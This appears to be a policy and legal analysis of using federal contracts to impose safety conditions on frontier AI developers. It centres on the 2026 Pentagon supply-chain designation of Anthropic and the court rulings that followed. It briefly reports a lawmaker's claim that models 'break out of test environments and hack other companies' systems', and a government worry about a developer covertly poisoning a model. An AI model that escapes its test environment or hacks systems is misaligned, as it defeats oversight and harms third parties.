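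The ruling is preliminary, and a separate suit by 19 states and Washington, D.C., is pending in the same court. The states argue that the terms are confusing and could penalise contractors for policies they have followed for decades, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *AG Clark brings lawsuit challenging Trump mandates on federal contractors* (2026). The government has asked the court to dismiss the states' case.

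The government's most successful defence of the diversity terms has been that they only require compliance with existing federal law. It could not use that defence for an AI condition, because no federal statute requires developers to test frontier models or limits the models they train.

### Three conditions for AI developers

A president who wanted to use contracts to reduce the danger from advanced AI might start by requiring each supplier to test the hacking ability of the model it is selling and give the results to the purchasing agency before delivery.

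This condition resembles the no-strike agreement in Boston. The agency wants to know whether a product is safe to put on its network, as any careful customer would. The condition would probably survive even the Ninth Circuit's narrow reading, because other procurement statutes let agencies specify what they need. A free speech challenge would be weak, since the developer only has to tell a customer about the product.

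The government could still attach conditions that go further than the law allows. Federal competition law lets an agency include restrictive requirements only as far as it needs them, unless another law authorises them. An agency that buys a chatbot to draft emails might struggle to justify making the supplier test whether the chatbot can help design a pathogen. A rival with a suitable but untested model could protest the requirement.

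The president might then require suppliers to test every model they release, including those they sell only to private customers. *Kahn* offers some support for this, because Carter's wage and price limits applied to a contractor's whole business. The government could argue that a firm that is careless with one model is likely to be careless with the others, since it uses the same staff and methods for all of them. It could add that a dangerous public model might help criminals attack federal networks.

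A judge who followed the Tenth Circuit might accept those arguments, but one who followed the Ninth Circuit would ask which provision lets the president regulate products that the government isn't buying, and no provision obviously does. The competition rules would also be harder to satisfy. If the developer had to publish the results, it could argue that the government was compelling speech outside the contract.

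An agency would face less legal risk if it asked for test results from a bidder's other models only as evidence that the bidder was fit to do the work. It could weigh those results along with the bidder's security record. This would give the government some information about private products without requiring every supplier to test them.

Suppose the president barred suppliers from training any model with more than a set amount of computing power. That condition would have almost nothing to do with what the government buys. A developer could deliver the model an agency ordered and still lose the contract because it ran an experiment in its own data centre. The cap might also leave the government with worse products, which would weaken the claim that the cap promotes efficient purchasing.

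The government's best argument would be that a future model could cause a disaster that taxpayers would have to pay for. But almost any limit on private business could save the government money by preventing some accident, an objection the Fifth Circuit raised to the vaccine mandate. A cap would also invite a challenge under the major questions doctrine, since it would restrain a whole industry's research. The Ninth Circuit declined to apply that doctrine to the wage rule, but presidents had set wages for contractors before. They have no similar history of using purchasing power to limit how much computing a firm may use for its own research.

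A developer might also claim that a training cap restricts speech because it stops the firm from creating an expressive product. That claim is less certain than the objection under the 1949 Act, because the government could reply that it was limiting the use of computers, regardless of what the model might later produce.

The limits on presidential orders matter less if a developer agrees to a contract term in a private negotiation. An agency has its own power to make contracts, and a developer that accepted a training cap would have little reason to sue. But the government could not count on every developer to agree, and a cap that left out one leading developer would do little to slow the race.

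### What a statute would change

The government can probably already require suppliers to test the models they sell to agencies, so a statute would add least here. Congress could still make the requirement uniform across agencies and harder for the next president to remove, as it did for accessible technology with Section 508.

A requirement that suppliers test all their models would benefit more from legislation. Congress could expressly make such testing a condition of federal business, much as it required chipmakers to limit their expansion in China in return for subsidies. Judges would then no longer have to decide whether the 1949 Act gave the president enough power to require the testing. The First Amendment would still apply, as it did in *Alliance for Open Society*, where the Court struck down a policy requirement that Congress itself had enacted.

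Congress would not need contracts to impose a training cap. It could regulate frontier training directly under its power over interstate commerce, whether or not a developer sells to the government, though courts could still review whether the law is constitutional.

A statute could also reduce what presidents can demand through contracts. If Congress required safety tests but guaranteed developers the right to train models of any size, a president who then refused to buy from firms that exceeded a size cap would face the problem Clinton faced in *Reich*. The refusal would punish conduct that Congress had chosen to protect.

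## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms

In 2026 Anthropic went to court in a dispute over contract conditions. It had refused the Pentagon's "any lawful use" term to keep its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon could have bought from another company, but the administration tried to bar Anthropic from all federal business and to stop every military supplier from dealing with it.

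### From the ultimatum to the removal order

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. Her ruling, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), contains a detailed chronology, most of it undisputed. Anthropic and the Pentagon began talks in autumn 2025 about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform.

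On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic representatives. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop other agencies and the military's partners from working with it, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

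Amodei publicly refused on February 26. President Trump responded on social media at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline. He told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and his ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

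Some agencies acted within hours. GSA suspended Claude on its USAi platform, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. State Department staff were to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub[contractor]". The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had built a safety classifier with Anthropic, sent the company stop-work orders.

The Pentagon wrote its justification after the announcement. Michael, who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page risk memorandum dated March 2. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning Michael emailed the company about the latest contract draft and said, "I think we are very close here." On March 5 or 6 (the two courts give different dates), the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180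 days. The order also applied to contracts with defence firms.

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws that let the government exclude a supplier as a supply-chain risk. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of either law, in September 2025.

Congress passed the older law, now 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 because it feared that counterfeit parts or malicious code could get into military systems. The law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it or "otherwise subvert" it. Such systems include those used for intelligence, commanding forces and operating weapons.

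Before using the 2010 law, the defence secretary must consult procurement officials and find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also tell congressional committees which alternatives he considered. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The secretary can then exclude the supplier from work on national security systems, whether as a contractor or a subcontractor. As Lin noted, the law does not let him exclude the supplier from other agencies' work or order all defence contractors to stop dealing with it.

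The newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. Its procurement section, 41 U.S.C. 4713, covers information technology generally and risks from "any person", including the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Any agency head can use it for the agency's own purchases. The agency must also rule out less intrusive measures, and it must normally give the supplier notice and 30 days to respond, but it can act first if national security makes the matter urgent.

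Hickey's *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026) explains that a supplier excluded under the 2018 law has 60 days to challenge the decision in the D.C. Circuit. No other court can hear that challenge. But the D.C. Circuit is an appeals court and generally can't be the first to hear other federal claims, according to Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026). Anthropic therefore filed two cases on March 9, one in Washington challenging the exclusion under the 2018 law and one in San Francisco challenging the designation under the 2010 law, the president's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors.

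On March 26 Lin issued a preliminary injunction that suspended everything Anthropic had challenged before her, but on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law. Its judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the military gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic was thus shut out of Pentagon contracts but could keep working with other agencies, MeriTalk reported.

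The later rulings left that division in place. On August 27 Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment on nearly all its claims, deciding them without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the 2018 law.

### Whether an open restriction can be a supply-chain risk

Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change the model's behaviour during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of Anthropic's limits. Anthropic gave Lin evidence that it could not do this, and the government did not rebut that evidence. Once the Pentagon installs a Claude model, Anthropic can't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before installing.

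The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version of Claude. Lin found no basis for this suspicion. She held that the 2010 law is aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in contract talks. The Pentagon had also given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while the same two restrictions were in force. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, so its remaining argument was that it no longer trusted Anthropic.

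Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion for himself and Judge Neomi Rao. He read the 2018 law's words broadly, using their dictionary meanings, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. To "manipulate" a product is to arrange, operate or control it skilfully, and to "deny" is to decline to grant or allow something. Anthropic controls Claude through training and won't allow certain uses, so under those meanings it can meet the law's definition without any hostile motive. Katsas accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

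Anthropic's evidence that it had no remote "kill switch" did not sway the majority. Katsas reasoned that the Pentagon will need new versions of Claude and that Anthropic shapes each one. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that he had said at the May hearing that AI would be "totally different" three months later.

A developer can build its preferences into the next model, as Katsas says, but the Pentagon can test that model first and decides whether to install it. His definitions would also cover almost any AI developer. OpenAI and Google shape their models through training too, and OpenAI says it controls the filters in its Pentagon service. The Pentagon would still have to show that a particular developer posed a security risk, but the judges gave it considerable deference on that question.

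Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and so requires deliberate, deceptive subversion. Under her reading, a contractor that is honest about its restrictions would not meet that definition. At the hearing, Henderson had called the designation "a spectacular overreach". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe the threats it had in mind.

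The majority's best textual point is that the 2018 law uses "any person" where the 2010 law uses "an adversary". But that wording covers who can create the risk and does little to settle whether openly enforcing a contract counts as manipulation. Henderson's reading fits the rest of the list better.

The courts do not directly contradict each other on the statutes. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower 2010 definition. The government had made a similar distinction weeks earlier, telling the D.C. Circuit that the designations were separate actions, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

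### Whether the Pentagon punished speech

The First Amendment rulings are harder to reconcile. Lin found direct evidence of retaliation in what officials wrote. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" when he announced its punishment. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

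Lin also relied on the timing of the government's actions. Anthropic had kept its restrictions for two years without the Pentagon calling them a security risk, and the private negotiations had been respectful. Nobody in the government raised a supply-chain designation until the dispute became public. Trump and Hegseth announced their measures the day after Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms.

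The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. But it also argued that Anthropic could secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said. If so, signing would not have removed the risk, and the refusal to sign could hardly explain the designation. Lin concluded that the government had not shown that the refusal alone would have led to the same measures.

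Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but held that the Pentagon excluded Claude because the company refused "a contract term that the Department deemed essential". The president's order and the ban on contractors were not before his court, but that explains only part of the difference, because Hegseth made both designations on the same day and Michael's memorandum was the main support for each.

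Katsas's account is plausible for a narrow exclusion, since the Pentagon might stop using a product over a company's refusal of its terms. But it can't explain why Hegseth tried to stop an aircraft maker from buying Claude for its civilian work. Lin's finding of retaliation is strongest for that ban and for the president's order, which covered agencies with no military role.

### Notice and alternatives

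Lin ruled that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before punishing it, and found no emergency that excused the failure. She also found that Hegseth had not properly considered less intrusive measures. He told Congress that none were available but did not say which he had examined. The risk assessment came from Michael, although Pentagon rules assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence.

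The D.C. Circuit was more forgiving of the Pentagon. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting materials on March 19, and Hegseth rejected the company's response on June 3, which led Anthropic to file a second petition as a precaution (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). Judge Katsas held that any earlier lack of notice was harmless because Anthropic had since made its case and Hegseth had rejected it. He also accepted that Hegseth could prefer cutting ties with Anthropic entirely to examining every contractor's use of Claude.

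The D.C. Circuit had been stricter a month earlier in a case about Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker that the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. According to Lin, the court refused in that case to presume that an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference. Hegseth did reconsider Anthropic's designation, but an official who has publicly called a decision "final" is unlikely to reverse it, so a hearing beforehand would have been more useful.

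### The appeals

On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also said the ruling conflicts with Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit precedent.

The court had not decided on the request by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. The exclusion stays in force in the meantime, and Anthropic could still go to the Supreme Court.

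The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear from public reports whether the government has appealed Lin's August judgment. She refused to delay her permanent injunction even for a week, noting that the government had been under the preliminary one for five months without identifying any harm.

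### What the exclusion covers in practice

Civilian agencies may use Claude, and GSA signed a new discount deal with Anthropic in October. Lin did not require anyone to buy Claude. She explicitly left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

Under the surviving designation, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. But the Justice Department conceded before Judge Lin that no statute supports Hegseth's wider ban on commercial activity with Anthropic. An aircraft maker may therefore use Claude to run its payroll or design an airliner's seating, but not in software it delivers to the Air Force.

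A company-wide licence is harder to divide, because the same subscription may serve engineers on both kinds of project. The Pentagon's rules under the 2010 law exempt equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally to a contract. That exemption is less useful to contractors now that the surviving designation rests on the 2018 law, which also covers products in which information technology is incidental. A contractor might have to separate its teams' accounts or keep records of which projects used Claude.

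Some contractors may decide this is too much trouble. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised them to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The Pentagon could also discourage contractors from using Claude without a formal ban. Lin noted that it has broad freedom to choose its contractors, so it could quietly pass over firms that continued to deal with Anthropic.

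The government has not treated Anthropic as dangerous in every setting. On April 17, Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on the Mythos model. Lin cites news reports from around then that NASA and the NSA had begun deploying it. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, whose leaders had just said in court that they could not trust Anthropic.

### What the refusal cost

Before Lin's first injunction, more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about the company or being associated with it. Defence contractors began reviewing their use of Claude, and many looked for ways to end it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which was unrelated to weapons.

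Anthropic told Lin that if all the measures took effect, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and that its total 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic was seeking an injunction, so it had reason to forecast large losses. But the government did not rebut the forecasts, and the reaction in the first month makes substantial losses believable.

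Those losses do not show in Anthropic's overall sales, and the government cited the company's growth as evidence that the designation had done little damage. Lin gave this argument little weight because the growth figures covered a period after she had blocked the measures. The government also pointed out that Anthropic's federal contracts were still in place, but Lin attributed that to her injunction as well.

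However, the exclusion under the 2018 law remained in force throughout that period. Anthropic's growth is therefore reasonable evidence that a fast-growing developer can survive losing the Pentagon as a customer. It does not show that Anthropic could have withstood the president's order and a boycott by every military contractor as easily.

Even the remaining exclusion may have been weaker in practice than on paper. The National Review opinion article *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* said that government staff and contractors reportedly kept using Claude while Lin's injunction was in place.

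Other suppliers also suffered. Trade associations told Lin that their members had to rework products containing Claude without clear guidance on what the rules required. They also feared the government could do the same to them without prior findings.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the judges listed 15 friend-of-the-court briefs supporting Anthropic and one supporting the Pentagon. Employees of OpenAI and Google backed Anthropic in a personal capacity, but no rival frontier developer filed in its own name.

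Anthropic's rivals did not join its refusal. OpenAI signed with the Pentagon on the day Hegseth announced Anthropic's exclusion, and Google followed. Both were already negotiating with the Pentagon, so they may not have signed out of fear. OpenAI obtained written limits, which suggests that the Pentagon would still bargain over wording with a company that accepted its basic principle.

### What the next firm would face

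Anthropic kept both restrictions and stayed in business, so a developer can refuse the Pentagon's terms. But the consequences went far beyond a lost contract, and Anthropic had to win an injunction within a month to avoid the worst of them. A smaller company might have lost its customers before a judge could act.

Suppose another developer earns $50 million a year directly from the Pentagon and $1 billion from firms that do some defence work, including $100 million for use on Pentagon contracts. If the Pentagon simply chose another supplier, as Lin said it may, the developer would lose $50 million. An exclusion like the one the D.C. Circuit upheld would put $150 million at risk. Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity would have threatened all $1.05 billion.

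Lin's ruling would protect another firm well if the Pentagon used the 2010 law again. Officials would need reason to suspect covert sabotage, and a disagreement over contract terms would not be enough. They could not order a boycott, and their angry public statements about the firm's views would be evidence against them.

But the Pentagon has little reason to use the 2010 law again now that a court has approved the broader 2018 law. It could rely on the 2018 law alone, give a firm 30 days' notice and describe the dispute in neutral language. The firm would have to go to the D.C. Circuit, where the September ruling binds later panels unless the full court or the Supreme Court overturns it. The outcome of the rehearing request therefore matters more to that firm than Lin's judgment.

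The ruling could also matter outside the Pentagon, because heads of civilian agencies can use the 2018 law too. Judges might defer less to an agency that buys chatbots for office work than to one fighting a war. A civilian agency would still need to identify a security risk, but under the majority's reading it would not have to prove bad intent.

Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon could simply have declined to buy Claude, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported. The majority let the Pentagon go further, which makes the threat of a supply-risk designation useful in negotiations even if officials never carry it out. Henderson warned that Anthropic's likely replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

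The rulings also give firms reasons both to publicise a dispute with the Pentagon and to keep it private. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reported that contractors might become more careful about publicising such disputes. But a firm that refused in private would have no public statement on which to base a retaliation claim like the one Anthropic won before Lin. Silence also would not protect it from exclusion under the 2018 law, since the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion because the company had refused the term.

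## Firms that decline federal business and the risks no contract reaches

Anthropic refused one Pentagon term but kept selling to civilian agencies, so federal contracts still bind it in some ways. A developer can put far more of its work beyond the reach of such contracts by declining all federal business, building a separate model for the government, or publishing a model's weights and letting others run it. Some risks also arise while a developer is training a model or using it only in-house, when agencies have nothing to buy.

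### Four ways out of a condition

A developer that doesn't sell to the government doesn't have to agree to its contract terms. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2024 that his new company, Safe Superintelligence, would release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence. A company with that plan needs investors but no customers, so an agency can't pressure it by threatening to buy elsewhere.

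A developer that does sell to agencies can confine a condition to a government version of its model, as long as the condition covers only what the agency buys. Whether it does so depends on cost. Suppose an agency requires a filter that blocks more hacking requests, and maintaining a separate government version costs $30 million a year. If the developer expects to lose $100 million a year in private sales by using the filter everywhere, it saves $70 million by leaving the filter out of its public product. If it expects to lose only $10 million, it saves $20 million by using the filter everywhere. Developers are therefore more likely to extend cheap safeguards to the public than expensive ones, such as a long delay before each release.

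An agency can use an open-weight model without dealing with its developer. A cloud host can download the weights and run the model for the agency, which can require the host to guard that copy and report changes to it. Anyone else can download the same weights and remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall them. More than 230 companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a letter in July 2026 urging the government to protect open-weight models. As Will reported, they argued that closed models can also be breached, or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. That is a fair point about inspection, but it doesn't give an agency leverage over the developer.

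The risks of training and internal use remain even when a developer has large federal contracts. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, complained in November that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). A model could do this before any customer has used it. The civilian purchasing clauses apply to models that agencies buy, so a developer could use a dangerous model to automate its own research for months without violating those clauses.

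### Four developers and four conditions

The table compares four hypothetical American developers with equally capable models. It shows the most that federal contracts could require of each, which is more than current clauses require. "By negotiation" means that the developer could agree to the term, but officials would have a weak legal basis for imposing it on every supplier.

| Developer | Notice of changes | Testing before release | Security of weights | Halt to training |
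|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells to the Pentagon | Yes, directly with the Pentagon | Yes for models the Pentagon buys; by negotiation for others | Yes for the Pentagon's copy, and arguably for every copy of that model | By negotiation with the Pentagon |
| Sells only to civilian agencies | Yes, directly with GSA or the agency | Yes for models an agency buys; by negotiation for others | Yes for the agency's copy, and arguably for every copy of that model | By negotiation, with less money on offer |
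| Reaches agencies only through a cloud host | Only through the host, if the developer accepts the term | The host can keep an untested model out of its federal service; it needs the developer's consent for anything more | Yes for the host's copy, through the host; for the developer's copies, only with its consent | Only if the host demanded it, which is very unlikely |
| Refuses all federal business | No, through nobody | No, through nobody | No, through nobody | No, through nobody |

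Contracts work best for requiring notice of changes, because a customer has an obvious interest in knowing when a product it uses changes. But the notice covers only the models that customer uses.

Officials could defend a requirement to secure model weights more easily than any other company-wide condition. A thief who steals a model from the developer's training system can study it for weaknesses and then attack the copy an agency runs, so the agency has a reason, as a buyer, to care about copies it will never use. This argument doesn't cover a different model that the developer keeps for private customers.

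In every row of the table, federal leverage is weakest for securing a halt to training, because a developer that agreed to stop could lose customers to a competitor that refuses all federal business.

A large cloud host may account for enough of a developer's sales to have bargaining power over it, but the host also earns money by reselling the model. It might prefer to drop the model from its federal catalogue and keep selling it to other customers.

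### How far flow-down reaches

Flow-down requirements could still apply to a developer with no federal contract, because many of its customers do federal work. Tillipman expects prime contractors to put incident reporting, cooperation with audits and limits on training with government data into subcontracts, reseller agreements and the terms for connecting software to a model.

Suppose an engineering firm builds a tool for the Energy Department on a model whose developer has never dealt with a federal agency. Under the department's flow-down clause, the firm should get the developer to promise notice of changes that affect safety. But the developer earns $10 billion a year and the firm spends $2 million of that, or 0.02%, so the developer can easily refuse. If it does, the clause protects the department from buying the model on bad terms but doesn't change the developer's conduct.

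GSA's clause does not reach as far down the supply chain. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that the final version does not separately define an LLM developer and treats only suppliers that handle government data as subcontractors. A developer can therefore be covered if officials' questions go to its own servers, but apparently not if a cloud host runs the same model.

The clause also does not cover contractors' internal use of AI. An aircraft maker can plan its staffing with a model from a developer that refuses federal business, and neither company has any obligation to GSA under the clause for that use.

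If contract requirements flow down only to suppliers that handle government data, agencies can use open-weight models more easily, but the government gives up any contractual leverage over a publisher that only posts weights online.

Congress could make flow-down much stronger. Under section 889 of a 2018 defence law, agencies may not contract with a company that uses certain Huawei or ZTE equipment as a substantial part of any system, even one unrelated to federal work. A similar law could bar agencies from hiring companies that use models from developers who refuse safety tests. A developer with no federal contract would then risk losing its largest business customers. Hegseth's attempted boycott of Anthropic was even broader, but no such law supported it.

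Such a law would also burden customers that had done nothing wrong. It would put little pressure on a developer that sold mainly to consumers or foreign companies, or had no customers at all.

### Which firms strict terms drive away

Conditions can also change which developers the government deals with. If an agency requires costly safety tests, the developers that already run them can comply most cheaply. Suppose a contract is worth $20 million in profit. Meeting the test requirement would cost a careful developer another $1 million, but a careless one would have to spend $50 million rebuilding its testing programme, so it leaves. Every remaining supplier then complies, but the condition has changed almost nothing, because the developer that most needed to change has gone.

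Requiring looser limits as a condition of federal business drives away the developers with the firmest objections. This happened in February 2026, when Anthropic kept its two exclusions and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later called the deal "rushed". Tillipman recounts that Altman also told employees he expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want".

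Altman's remark shows that he felt pressure from less demanding rivals. It is weak evidence about xAI, since he was predicting a competitor's behaviour and the text of xAI's terms is not public. The Pentagon also accepted some written limits from OpenAI, so it did not simply give the business to whichever firm asked for no limits.

Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott helped make Claude the most downloaded app in the App Store. Tillipman attributes OpenAI's later surveillance amendment to this backlash. A developer that refuses a federal term can therefore win customers elsewhere, and the firm that replaces it may have to ask the government for better terms.

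When the government drives a developer away, it can lose information as well as a product. Under the Pentagon's 2025 agreements, for example, developers had to provide briefings and risk forecasts. Anthropic's agreement on model testing is with the Commerce Department, so the government could still get information that way if the company's business with the Pentagon ended.

There is less evidence from civilian contracting. Will reported that companies commenting on GSA's June draft over the summer warned that they might look for government business outside GSA. GSA then softened the clause, and Anthropic signed its new discount deal eight days after the final version took effect. The final terms require so little of frontier developers that their willingness to stay is weak evidence of how they would respond to compulsory testing or a delay before release.

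### What happened with synthetic DNA

Biologists order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, and someone could use the same service to assemble a dangerous virus. Suppliers can reduce that risk by checking who the customer is and comparing each order with known dangerous sequences. Federal policy on this screening has relied on conditions attached to federal funding, so it shows how well a safety condition works when some buyers don't need that funding.

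The government first issued voluntary guidance on nucleic acid screening in 2010. Industry turned the guidance into standards and updated them in 2017, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). President Biden's 2023 AI order led to a funding condition. Under a framework the White House science office released on April 29, 2024, recipients of federal life-sciences money had to buy synthetic DNA, and benchtop machines that make it, from suppliers that followed the framework.

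On May 5, 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the condition within 90 days, and the government's page on the policy, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, told researchers to wait for the new version. The replacement came out on November 5, 2026, eighteen months after the order. According to the journal Science's account, relayed by 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, federally funded researchers must buy from officially approved suppliers, which verify customers and screen their orders, and the government will phase in the rules over 340 days.

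Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. But Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology pointed out that the policy covers only researchers who receive federal money. He hopes it will lead suppliers to screen all their customers, which would make it harder for a skilled individual to get dangerous sequences. A supplier that serves many universities may well screen everyone, because that could be simpler than running two ordering systems. Someone planning an attack could still look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

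The policy has other gaps with close parallels in AI. It requires screening only for sequences of at least 50 base pairs, the paired units of DNA, and Esvelt worries that a buyer could order shorter pieces from several suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University says the policy covers new benchtop machines but not the many already in laboratories. It encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy old machines back. These machines resemble published model weights because a condition on future sales doesn't retrieve what people already have. Endy also doubts that the National Institute of Standards and Technology will get enough money to do the checking.

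Federal funding conditions should work better for DNA synthesis screening than for frontier AI, since federal money pays for more than half of university research but accounts for only a small part of frontier developers' sales. Many experts still want a statute. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, argues in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that Congress can cover those without federal grants by using legislative text that already exists. In June 2026, the chief executives of major AI laboratories joined scientists and former White House officials in asking for mandatory screening and recordkeeping, according to GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* (2026).

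The case for conditions is that they can start before Congress acts. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists congressional gridlock among the obstacles and recommends federal procurement requirements as one tool among several. Hopkins also thinks foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their access to the American market. Frontier AI developers could respond similarly if the government became an important enough customer, but they have much less reason to want federal agencies as customers than foreign DNA suppliers have to want federally funded buyers.

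### Laws that apply without a contract

Even without a new law, officials can influence a developer that refuses federal business. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6's first release at the government's request, then waited for the administration to approve a broad launch, which Axios reported on July 8. Officials could make the same request of a developer with no federal customers, and the threat of export controls might persuade it to comply. But a request creates no lasting duty, and the next administration might not make it.

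California, New York and Illinois have each passed laws that impose duties on frontier developers covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires some of the notice that federal contracts can't require from firms that decline them. Developers must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, and they generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that says how they protect unreleased weights and manage catastrophic risks from using models internally. The framework requirement applies to work that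 no federal purchasing clause covers, but each developer writes its own commitments and could make them weak.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). An auditor could check whether a developer secures its model weights as promised, even if the developer has never sold to a federal agency.

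None of the three laws requires a developer to get government approval before release, or provides for a halt to training. Their penalties are also small. IAPP's *A view from DC* puts the caps at between $1 million and $3 million. In June, Anthropic was earning $90 million a day, or $3 million every 48 minutes. A federal draft from June would have allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a violation that lasted 100 days could have cost $100 million.

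That draft, the Great American AI Act, would have restricted state legislation for three years (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, followed it in July with the FRONTIER Act, which would also have blocked new state laws on transparency, auditing and incident reporting. But by December 4, none of the three main federal proposals would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None of the three has become law, but all would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

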